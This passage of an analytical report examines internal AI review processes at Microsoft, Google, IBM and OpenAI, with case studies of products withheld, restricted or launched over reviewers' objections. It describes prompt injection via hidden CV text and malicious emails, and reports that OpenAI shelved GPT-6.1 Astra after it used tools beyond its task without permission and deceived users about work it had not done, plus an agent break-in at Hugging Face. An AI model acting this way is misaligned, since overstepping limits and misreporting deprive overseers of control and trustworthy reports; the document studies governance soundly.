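The team then has to show that it has mapped, measured and managed the risks, terms that come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means identifying what could go wrong. For example, the recruiting tool might mark down people who took time off to raise children, or follow an instruction that a candidate had hidden in white text on a CV.

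The team could measure the first risk by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and comparing the rankings. For the second, it could plant hidden instructions in a few hundred CVs and count how many the tool followed. To manage the risks, it might remove invisible text, show the recruiter the reasons for each suggestion, and prevent the tool from rejecting anyone by itself. The team would then repeat the tests to see whether these safeguards worked.

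Product teams run many of these tests themselves. Central teams evaluate high-impact products, and Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks new and especially risky technologies. The Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Microsoft assesses thousands of generative AI releases a year, so the Red Team probably cannot examine most of them individually. However, one test of a model may be useful for many products.

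In the pre-release review, experts from outside the product team examine the test results and safeguards, and can recommend or require further work. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that when these reviewers find gaps, they work with the product's leaders to "agree on further mitigations and next steps". This is a reasonable way to solve a technical problem, but Microsoft's description doesn't cover what happens if they cannot agree.

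Microsoft often releases a product to a small group before making it widely available. This lets the team look for problems that the tests missed, but it only helps if someone is willing to delay the wider release when problems appear.

### Which uses count as sensitive?

The recruiting tool would also need a Sensitive Use review, because it could affect whether someone gets a job. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

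- have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might

The first criterion was narrower in the older training material, where it covered AI that might directly deny someone an important service, such as a loan or housing. The current wording clearly covers a tool that only advises a recruiter, which the older wording might not have.

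The process depends on employees recognising and reporting sensitive uses. Microsoft trains them to do so, and 99% have completed the latest edition of its business conduct course, which covers responsible AI. The completion rate doesn't measure how many sensitive products employees failed to report.

Once a team submits a case, the Sensitive Uses team confirms whether it meets the criteria. Its members have backgrounds in engineering, law, social science, cybersecurity and other fields, and they can call on the Sensitive Uses Panel. The Sensitive Uses team then issues product-specific requirements, which often go beyond the general Standard. Microsoft also uses the process to decide how to treat controversial technologies. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) said that it would carefully analyse every system that claimed to detect people's emotions,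 and that Sensitive Use reviews would provide guidance on high-impact cases.

### About ten reviews a day

The Sensitive Use process began in 2017, and Microsoft has counted submissions since 2019. By June 2026 there had been more than 1,900. The company's annual reports give some figures for individual years. A dash in the table means the report's account of release decisions has no figure.

| Period | Sensitive Use cases | Generative AI reviews |
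|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 300 | — |
| 2024 | — | More than 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Nearly 2,500 |

About a quarter of all Sensitive Use cases since 2019 arrived in the latest year. The growth was fairly steady. In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted just over 900 cases in total. If that count ran to the end of 2023, about 550 more cases arrived over the next 18 months, or roughly 370 a year. The annual rate then rose to more than 450.

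Generative AI reviews grew faster, nearly doubling between 2024 and the year to June 2026. By then, Microsoft was handling about ten each working day.

Ten cases a day may be manageable. Some are small changes, such as moving an existing product to a newer model or adding a language, and a specialist might deal with one in an afternoon. But Microsoft does not say how many people review cases or how long each review takes. If the number of reviewers stayed the same while cases doubled, they would have had half as much time for each. Automatic routing might have saved enough time to make up for this, or it might have let more products through with little human attention.

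It is also unclear what the figures count. The 2026 report describes the nearly 2,500 cases both as completed reviews and as cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance". The two totals probably overlap, since 77% of Sensitive Use cases in 2024 involved generative AI. Adding them could count the same product twice. Readers also cannot compare them directly with Google's figure of more than 500 reviews in 2023, because the two companies may divide the same amount of work into different numbers of reviews.

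The Sensitive Use figures show what kinds of product now need the most attention. More than 30% of the cases in the latest year involved agents or other AI with some autonomy. Nearly 30%, or about 135 cases, were systems built for particular customers. Around a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

### Copilot Cowork: an agent that sends your emails

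Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365, the company's office software. A user can ask it to arrange a meeting, for example, and it will check calendars and email the invitations.

Microsoft says Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act, but does not specify which of the three criteria it met. The Sensitive Uses reviewers worked with the AI Red Team and identified several main risks. Users might get Cowork to ignore its safety rules, or it might produce harmful content or make mistakes. It might also follow malicious instructions hidden in something it read, such as an email from a stranger.

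The product team then designed its own tests for these risks. In its report, Microsoft says Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the attacks, but it gives no numbers and doesn't say what the team compared the results with.

The team added several safeguards. Cowork has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It warns the user about possible hidden instructions and refuses to assess an individual employee's performance. It can open only the files and accounts the user can already open.

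The reviewers may have asked for some of these safeguards, but the report does not attribute any of them to the review. At least one, the limit on access to files, would probably have existed anyway, since the 2025 report described it as a core part of the design of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that includes Cowork. Readers can conclude only that the reviewers helped choose which risks the product team tested.

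Cowork entered early access in late March 2026 and general release in June. The report does not say whether the review changed either date.

### Copilot Health: a chatbot for medical questions

Copilot Health answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records and fitness tracker data. It went through a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive.

According to the report, the product team identified the risks in this case, working closely with the Office of Responsible AI. The two risks were that answers might not come from credible sources and that the chatbot might answer before it had enough information. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could make a blood clot more likely.

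The product team made Copilot Health ask follow-up questions if the user consents. The team also used a published framework to choose credible health sources, and added information written by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in testing, along with members of the public. Microsoft released the product to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

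This is much more evidence of careful work than the report gives for Cowork, but it's still hard to know what the review contributed. A company launching a medical chatbot has good commercial reasons to consult doctors and use reliable sources, even if nobody requires it to. The report also leaves out the test results, including how often clinicians found dangerous answers and whether the follow-up questions made them less common.

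Microsoft's 2025 report drew a clearer connection between a review and a product. Smart Impression drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report, and one risk was that it would mention something the radiologist had not found. The Sensitive Uses team issued requirements for the tool. Microsoft says the product team responded by leaving it off by default and making radiologists approve every draft before it could enter a patient's record. The report still doesn't show what the product team had originally planned.

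### Who can overrule the Office of Responsible AI?

The accounts of release decisions in the three annual reports don't say how many products reviewers refused, delayed or referred to more senior people. The older training page says that reviewers sometimes advised teams against going ahead with a project, but not how often. In one case it describes, the Aether working group declined to support face recognition during police traffic stops but allowed a limited trial inside prisons.

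Under that older procedure, the company's senior leadership team made the final decision on new and high-impact cases. Aether could only advise the team, so the executives could overrule the reviewers on the products where a mistake might do the most harm.

The recent reports don't name anyone who settles such disagreements. If a vice-president rejected a requirement from the Office of Responsible AI, the dispute would presumably go to the Council's leaders, Smith and Scott, or to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The office probably does not make the final decision, since a diagram in the 2025 report places it below the executive leadership. Smith might be more willing than Scott to support a delay, because he is not directly in charge of building AI products, while Scott's responsibilities include AI.

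Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy in the year to June 2026 to cover concerns about AI. This gives reviewers another way to object after losing an argument, although the reports do not say whether any have used it.

### How much can outsiders rely on these reviews?

Microsoft's reviewers work from a more detailed standard than Google's AI Principles. They can ask whether a team completed a particular test, and the 2022 version of the standard requires teams to define acceptable results. But the teams set most of those thresholds themselves, and the public report does not include the current requirements.

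Reviewers can see the product team's documents and test results through a central workflow tool, which Microsoft introduced in 2024. In the riskiest cases they can also use evidence from the Red Team. For routine products they depend more heavily on tests run by the product team, which wants to launch.

The reviewers work within management, not in an independent internal audit function. Briefing a board committee gives directors some knowledge of the programme but does not make the reviewers answerable to the board.

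Some rules can clearly stop a project. Under the 2022 Standard, a team cannot begin development until reviewers approve its impact assessment. The new Deployer Chapter bars uses in restricted categories. The rules are much less clear about stopping an ordinary product shortly before launch. The most explicit stopping rule in the 2026 report comes from the team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's website. The team halts deployment if scores on automated tests of accuracy and safety fall below a set level. Product and deployment staff apply this rule themselves, without waiting for a central reviewer to object.

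The process should leave a good internal record for an investigator at Microsoft, including the impact assessment, the test results, the plan for dealing with missed criteria and, if another company made the AI, the reason for accepting the remaining risk. Outsiders get model cards and similar documents about platforms and applications, but these usually leave out the reviewers' objections.

Independent bodies also examine Microsoft's procedures for handling risk when they certify its products under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Copilot Health, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several other products have this certification. It is useful evidence that the procedures exist and that Microsoft applies them, but customers cannot tell from a certificate whether an executive accepted the reviewers' advice on the product they are using.

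## When has a review stopped, delayed or changed a product?

Google, Microsoft and IBM have named a few AI products that they withheld, restricted or withdrew after an internal review. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another after internal tests. The evidence that a review caused the decision is strong in two of these cases and weaker in the rest.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a review changed a product, an outsider would need evidence of four things:

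- a plan for the product that existed before the review
- a finding by the reviewers
- a decision that differed from the plan
- no simpler explanation, such as bad publicity, weak demand or technology that did not work

Suppose a company cancels a planned face-grouping feature in its photo app. If the launch date was already set, and the company cancelled the feature a week after auditors found that it worked less well on darker faces, the audit is the most likely cause. If a newspaper had just exposed the same fault in a rival's app, the company might have cancelled the feature even without the audit. Both causes can also work together, because managers who fear bad press may pay more attention to their auditors.

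In the table, the evidence is strong if it covers all four points, moderate if one is missing or doubtful, and weak if more than one is. The grades reflect what outsiders can know, so a review may have mattered a great deal even where the evidence is weak.

| Case | What the company did | Evidence that a review caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: credit scoring, 2020 | Refused a client and paused similar deals | Strong |
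| Google: emotion recognition, 2020–2021 | Blocked 13 new emotions | Moderate |
| Google: general-purpose face recognition, 2018 | Held it back | Weak |
| Google: celebrity recognition, 2019 | Released it with restrictions | Moderate |
| Google: LaMDA chatbot, 2022 | Limited public access | Weak |
| Google: Imagen image generator, 2022 | Restricted pictures of people and withheld the model | Moderate |
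| Microsoft: synthetic voice, 2021 | Released it with restrictions after a long review | Moderate |
| Microsoft: face recognition for a California police force | Refused the request | Moderate |
| Microsoft: face recognition for all US police, 2020 | Ruled out sales until Congress passed a law | Weak |
| Microsoft: emotion inference, 2022 | Withdrew it from general sale | Moderate |
| IBM: fever and mask detection, 2020 | Refused a client | Moderate |
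| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Slowed the release | Moderate |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved the release | Strong |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT "adult mode", March 2026 | Shelved the project | Weak |

### A lending product that Google Cloud wanted to sell

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud for an AI system to help it decide whom to lend money to, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Claims Journal (2021). Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Google Cloud already had banks such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank as customers. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and wanted a foothold.

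The proposal went to Google Cloud's deal committee, known internally as Lemonaid. About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers discussed it for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. They concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and might therefore repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They also told staff to turn down every deal involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company.

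This is the best-documented refusal at Google. A client had made a specific proposal, the committee objected on specific grounds, and the company gave up business it wanted. Google might have refused anyway for fear of breaking anti-discrimination law, but that fear would stem from the same bias the committee identified.

One weakness of this account is that the details of the vote come from Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee. In 2021, Google also described the deal committee as four senior executives, not about 20 members, perhaps because it counted only those whose agreement was necessary.

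The decision was also only a partial defeat for the sales department. Pizzo Frey's counterpart in sales had wanted a general ruling too, presumably because salespeople waste time on deals that a committee will reject. The ban was meant to be temporary, and the committee told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit products once research on bias had improved.

### Thirteen emotions that Google did not add

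According to Claims Journal, Google Cloud's product committee, known as Iced Tea, blocked plans to expand a service that sorted photos of people by expression. Google had sold the service since 2015 with four expressions (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise), and the plans would have added 13 more, including embarrassment and contentment.

The committee was following a 2020 ruling by the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's top review body. The council had held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. A shop using such a service to measure customer satisfaction might mistake politeness for contentment.

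That objection applied equally to the four emotions already on sale. Iced Tea put the old service under review in 2021, and Google said it might replace the service with one that described movements, such as a frown, without interpreting them. When Reuters published its investigation, Google had blocked the new emotions but not yet withdrawn the old ones. Removing a feature that customers have built into their own software is much harder than cancelling a planned one.

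Google gave no estimate of the revenue at stake. Researchers and campaigners had already criticised emotion recognition publicly, so the company had some reason to avoid the subject even without a review.

### Face recognition, withheld and then narrowed

Google's 2018 decision to hold back general-purpose face recognition is better known but harder to credit to a review. Google said only that it wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" first. It did not publish a launch plan or the reviewers' findings.

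Bad publicity is a serious rival explanation. VentureBeat reported that more than 4,000 Google employees had signed the letter against Project Maven that year and dozens had resigned. Amazon was facing criticism for supplying its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police in Florida and Oregon. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that, in its test, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a set of 25,000 police mugshots. Amazon disputed the test. Google could see that there were customers for such a product, but also that selling it might damage the company's reputation.

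Google's celebrity recognition service gives somewhat better evidence. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed how the service might affect human rights before Google released it in 2019. Google offered it only to approved media companies, for a fixed list of famous people who could ask to be removed. A film archive could find every clip of a particular actor on the list, but couldn't use the service to identify people in a crowd. Google has not published the original design, so outsiders can't tell which restrictions came from the assessment and which the product team had already planned.

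### Google's chatbots and image generators before 2023

In 2022 Google let outsiders try its LaMDA chatbot only in limited experiments, through an online service called AI Test Kitchen. Google said it was being careful because of concerns about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to attribute human qualities to chatbots. It did not say what each of LaMDA's eleven reviews found or whether anyone had proposed a wider release.

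In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed to release an earlier chatbot to the public and that executives had repeatedly refused. At least once, the executives said the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that made things up could damage trust in Google's search engine, and one that answered questions directly might leave less room for adverts. These reasons weakened once ChatGPT became popular, and Google released its own public chatbot, Bard, within months. The company had been cautious before then, but public evidence does not show how much of that caution came from reviewers.

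Reviewers of Google's image generators, Parti and Imagen, recognised that people could use them to make deepfakes, violent images and pornography. Google therefore blocked the models from generating images of people, even in early tests by its own employees. Employees complained, especially because other companies' models could depict people.

Researchers then looked for a safer way to relax the rule. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and tested whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. The software worked well enough for Google to allow pictures of people without photorealistic faces, such as a cartoon of a doctor.

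That addressed much of the concern about deepfakes but did not prevent stereotypes. In an early assessment, Google found that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Google cites these limitations as a reason it did not release the model.

The case is useful because it shows a restriction, an objection from users, an experiment and a revised restriction. The review may not have stopped a public launch, since Google does not mention a planned date. Imagen was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things, which would have been a reason to delay it even without an ethical concern.

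### Synthetic voices and police cameras at Microsoft

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. It could help people who have lost the ability to speak, but others could use it to commit fraud or fake a politician's statements. Natasha Crampton told Reuters that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, before approving a full release in February 2021.

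Customers, such as the telecoms company AT&T, have to apply for access and describe what they want to do. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, Microsoft also requires the speaker's consent and uses technical checks to confirm that the speaker is taking part. An advertising agency therefore could not simply upload an old interview with an actor and start producing new lines.

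A two-year debate that reached Microsoft's president is good evidence that the review affected the product. But engineers may have spent some of that time improving the software, and the company has not published the conditions the product team first proposed. The restrictions also made the product easier to sell to companies worried about misuse, so they may have cost Microsoft less than they appear to.

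Microsoft also refused a California police department's request for real-time face recognition in body-worn cameras and patrol cars. Biometric Update reports that the company called this use "premature", and that the Sensitive Uses process helped persuade it that society needed to discuss the technology and pass laws first. This may be the traffic-stop case in Microsoft's older training material. Microsoft did not disclose the contract's value.

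Microsoft announced a broader restriction in June 2020, when Brad Smith said that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it. The timing suggests a simpler explanation than an internal review. He spoke during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, days after IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions. Microsoft said that it was not selling the technology to US police at the time, so it gave up potential contracts but no existing revenue.

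Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IBM refused a client's request to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. Its AI Ethics Board of about 20 department leaders decided that manual checks would work and would be less intrusive, because nobody would need to keep the photos. Within months, IBM announced that it was giving up its face-recognition service, so it may already have been losing interest in that business.

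### A product Microsoft took away from customers

In its June 2022 framework, Microsoft announced that it would retire the Azure Face features meant to infer people's emotions, age, gender and several other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them.

Microsoft said that experts disagreed about what emotions are and that the software's guesses might not hold across regions and groups of people. It also raised privacy concerns. The company presented the change as part of making the service comply with its new Responsible AI Standard. It kept some of the features for narrow purposes such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

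Customers were already using this product, and some had to change their software, so this case avoids the common problem of not knowing whether the company had really planned to sell it. The reviewers' role is less certain, because Microsoft did not say whether a Sensitive Use review led to the withdrawal or whether executives decided on it while rewriting the Standard. Outside criticism and the European Union's proposed AI law would also have made emotion recognition less attractive.

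### GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026. It was expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI might have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September.

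The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model did not follow its instructions closely enough and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission. She said it was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done. An engineer who asked such a model to fix and test a program might get a report of tests that it had never run.

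OpenAI had a product, an approximate date and a commercial reason to go ahead, but it reversed its plan after its testers found specific faults. Weak demand is unlikely to explain the reversal, since many business customers want a model that works well without supervision.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive for the delay. OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and another such incident could have hurt it more than a delay. But that risk also gave OpenAI a reason to take the test results seriously, and confirming that its new model deceived people did little to improve its image.

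This decision was also easier for the company to make than some others. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it gave up an upgrade while its main product stayed on sale. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its headline. The quoted words imply that OpenAI had a threshold, but Gangwar's account gives no score and does not say who made the final decision. Readers therefore can't judge how far the model fell short, or whether a small commercial advantage would have been enough to change the result.

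Employees may still use a model after its public release is shelved. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

### A slower launch and an abandoned one

OpenAI had also slowed the release of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said that after internal evaluations it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a critical model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter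 security requirements.

This delay put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that rival Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations, on 3 September, and reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Businesses could use the early access to fix weaknesses before more people had the model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

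The test results and a real security failure, the Hugging Face break-in, gave OpenAI's managers reasons to slow down at about the same time that summer. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the break-in. It held back some larger training runs for future versions until they met new security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. The reports don't give the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

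There is much weaker evidence that a review stopped ChatGPT's "adult mode", a sexually explicit version that OpenAI shelved indefinitely in March 2026. The company said it wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people. But it cited a lack of data, not a finding that the product was harmful, and it was also dropping other projects that Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) calls "side quests". OpenAI could have given the same explanation if it had wanted to save money and avoid controversy.

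### Why most of the refusals involve business customers

Many of these products were for sale to other organisations. Credit scoring, emotion recognition, synthetic voices and police cameras all matter, but none was a flagship product like Google Search or Microsoft Office. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case of a company dropping a planned release of a flagship product.

Reviews may stop custom deals more readily than consumer products because refusing one bank loses the company one contract, whereas delaying a flagship product affects millions of users and perhaps the share price. Reviewers of a custom deal also know who the customer is and what it wants to do, so they can make a more specific objection. But the difference may be smaller than these cases suggest, because a client's request is a record of what was planned before the review, while product teams can change a consumer feature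 many times before launch without anyone outside noticing.

The choice of sources creates another bias. Reuters spoke to the people in charge of AI ethics, who had good reason to describe successful vetoes, and most of the other details come from the companies' own announcements. Unhappy employees are more likely to tell a reporter about a review that failed, so neither kind of account shows how often reviews succeed.

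The named Google and Microsoft cases date from 2022 or earlier, before the rush to release generative AI. Both companies now conduct many more reviews, so they have presumably had more opportunities to refuse something. They may be refusing less often or may have stopped publishing examples.

In 2021, rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions of this importance alone, because their committees could not be truly independent. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought a transparent and independent committee could be the best solution, but did not consider it realistic. US congressman Bill Foster said that a company asked to give up profits will worry about its shareholders and competitors. The companies replied that they would welcome clear and flexible regulation, and that acting responsibly was in their financial interest.

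If responsible behaviour is usually profitable, as the companies say, then most of their good decisions cannot show whether reviewers have any power. The most informative cases are those where the responsible decision meant giving up money the company wanted. Google's lending decision is the only refusal above with even a rough estimate of the market's size.

### Changes that leave no refusal

The companies can reasonably answer that counting refusals leaves out most of what reviewers do, because a reviewer who advises a team early may persuade it to change a design before anyone proposes a launch. Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, write that Google's governance identifies and reduces risks before products launch, and that responsibly developed products become successful ones. They were the Google executives in charge of responsible-AI research and the reviews.

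According to Google, a 2018 review led researchers working on lip-reading software to explain how it could help people with disabilities and to describe limits that made it less useful for spying. Google does not say that the researchers changed the software itself.

In 2022 a Google team asked reviewers to examine a dataset for measuring gender mistakes in translation. The reviewers checked, among other things, how the researchers had balanced men and women and whether they had included enough non-Western names. They recommended that the team publish a data card, a document explaining how it had made and tested the dataset. This is the only change that Google clearly attributes to the reviewers. Google also reports that newer translation models made 67% fewer gender errors on this dataset than older ones, but that improvement came from the researchers, who had designed the newer models to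 use the surrounding sentences.

Early advice has therefore changed products, but the published examples are mostly small. Its effect is also hard to check, because a team that changes its plan after an informal conversation may leave no record of the original.

Microsoft could provide better evidence, because its impact assessments should record what teams first proposed. It could publish those proposals for a random sample of 50 products, along with what the reviewers asked for and what customers got. It could remove commercial secrets and still show how many requests the teams accepted, and whether they accepted any that lost them users or delayed a launch.

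## Did launch and commercial pressure override reviewers at Google?

In March 2023 Google released Bard, a chatbot that two of its reviewers had reportedly recommended blocking. This is the best-documented override at the company. Two later disputes are harder to classify because no reviewer's objection has become public in either. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published details of the safety tests. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work while hundreds of employees protested.

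### Bard: from "code red" to launch

Most of the public evidence about the Bard review comes from two press investigations from April 2023. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints one by the New York Times, whose reporters spoke to 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints one by Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to 18 current and former Google workers. Both teams also saw internal documents. The people who described the review itself were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both teams, so the two accounts can't be treated as fully independent.

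OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had withheld its own similar chatbots from the public, partly out of caution, but by December its leaders had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the Times, reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who decided the hardest review cases. Jen Gennai, whose Responsible Innovation team ran the reviews, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she quoted Walker as telling the council, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said he told the executives to fast-track AI projects, and that some of them answered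 that they would maintain safety standards. The recording is much better evidence of what Gennai told the reviewers than of what Walker said, which it reports only second-hand.

In December Gennai had also warned her team that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on several measures of readiness, according to Insurance Journal. A product still needed 100% on child safety, but for fairness, Gennai said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg did not explain what the percentages measured, so it is unclear how much bias such a score would allow.

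Employees who tried Bard before its launch reported serious faults. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice would probably injure or kill someone. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. These opinions were not review findings, but they suggest that other employees shared the reviewers' doubts.

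Gennai's team had already recorded concerns that chatbots could produce false information, hurt people who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its release. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

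Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

### Gennai's explanation

Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" in the document and added risks and harms to it. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had sent the expanded analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

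Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Both sides therefore accept that the reviewers assessed Bard, that Gennai changed their assessment, and that Google then launched Bard as an experiment. In her published replies, Gennai does not deny that the reviewers recommended blocking the launch, and her explanation would make little sense if they hadn't. The dispute is mainly about her changes to the assessment. Both descriptions of those changes could be true, since she could have added new risks to the list while describing the existing ones as less severe.

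It is also unclear what the senior leaders saw. If they received the list of risks without the recommendation, they may not have known that the people who had studied Bard most closely wanted to stop it. Gennai did not name the leaders' group, but its membership resembles that of the council Walker had addressed.

### What the word "experiment" changed

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. According to Gennai, the label also removed the reviewers' right to give an opinion on the launch.

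The reviewers knew about Bard's safeguards and still thought it wasn't ready. A small trial with warnings can be a real safeguard, but the reviewers were best placed to judge whether the launch was limited enough.

Gennai's rule seems to conflict with the executive council's 2021 decision that every large language model needed a full review before launch, because a full review normally included deciding whether to go ahead. Employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that most product reviews were voluntary, so the policy may have lapsed. Alternatively, Google may have made an exception for experiments. It has not published a rule that would clarify this.

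Even if Gennai's corrections were right, Google overrode its reviewers by launching Bard against their recommendation. An override alone doesn't prove misconduct, and neither news organisation reported that Bard's advice had injured anyone.

The two versions of the evaluation would be the most useful further evidence. If they showed that Gennai had left the severity ratings alone, and if a written rule from before Bard barred reviewers from making recommendations about experiments, the launch would look more like an ordinary decision to accept known risks. If the ratings had fallen without a new test result to justify it, the case for an override would be even stronger.

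Google may have shortened the review as well. The proposed green lane shows that managers wanted faster reviews, but it is unclear from the reports whether Bard went through it or how long its reviewers had. To tell whether the review was shortened, an outsider would need its dates and the usual review time for a comparable product.

The evidence of launch pressure is better here than in most disputes about internal reviews, because it includes an account of what a senior executive told the council. Workers also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to kill them. In January, Google had laid off at least three members of the responsible-AI team, including its head of governance and programmes. Those layoffs were part of a cut of about 12,000 jobs across the company, so they are weaker evidence that Google was targeting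 reviewers.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and said it beat rivals on common tests by "meaningful margins". Within days, Google offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap".

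It did not publish a model card at the same time. The documents appeared in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, with no safety report |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with details of specific evaluations |
| Late June | A longer technical report |

People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days before they could read about its evaluations in any detail. In the April update, Google reported that the model was significantly better than earlier models in areas including hacking, but had not reached a dangerous level. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them.

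Critics said that Google had broken public promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identifies three. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones, covering safety evaluations and important limitations. That October, it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which became the centre of the dispute.

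In two of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing those risks. Both promises were voluntary, and neither set a deadline for publishing a report.

This makes the alleged breach less clear than the headlines suggested. The activist group PauseAI argues in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the late report broke the spirit of the first promise. It considers the second explicitly violated because Google would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind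 of ‘breach of trust’*).

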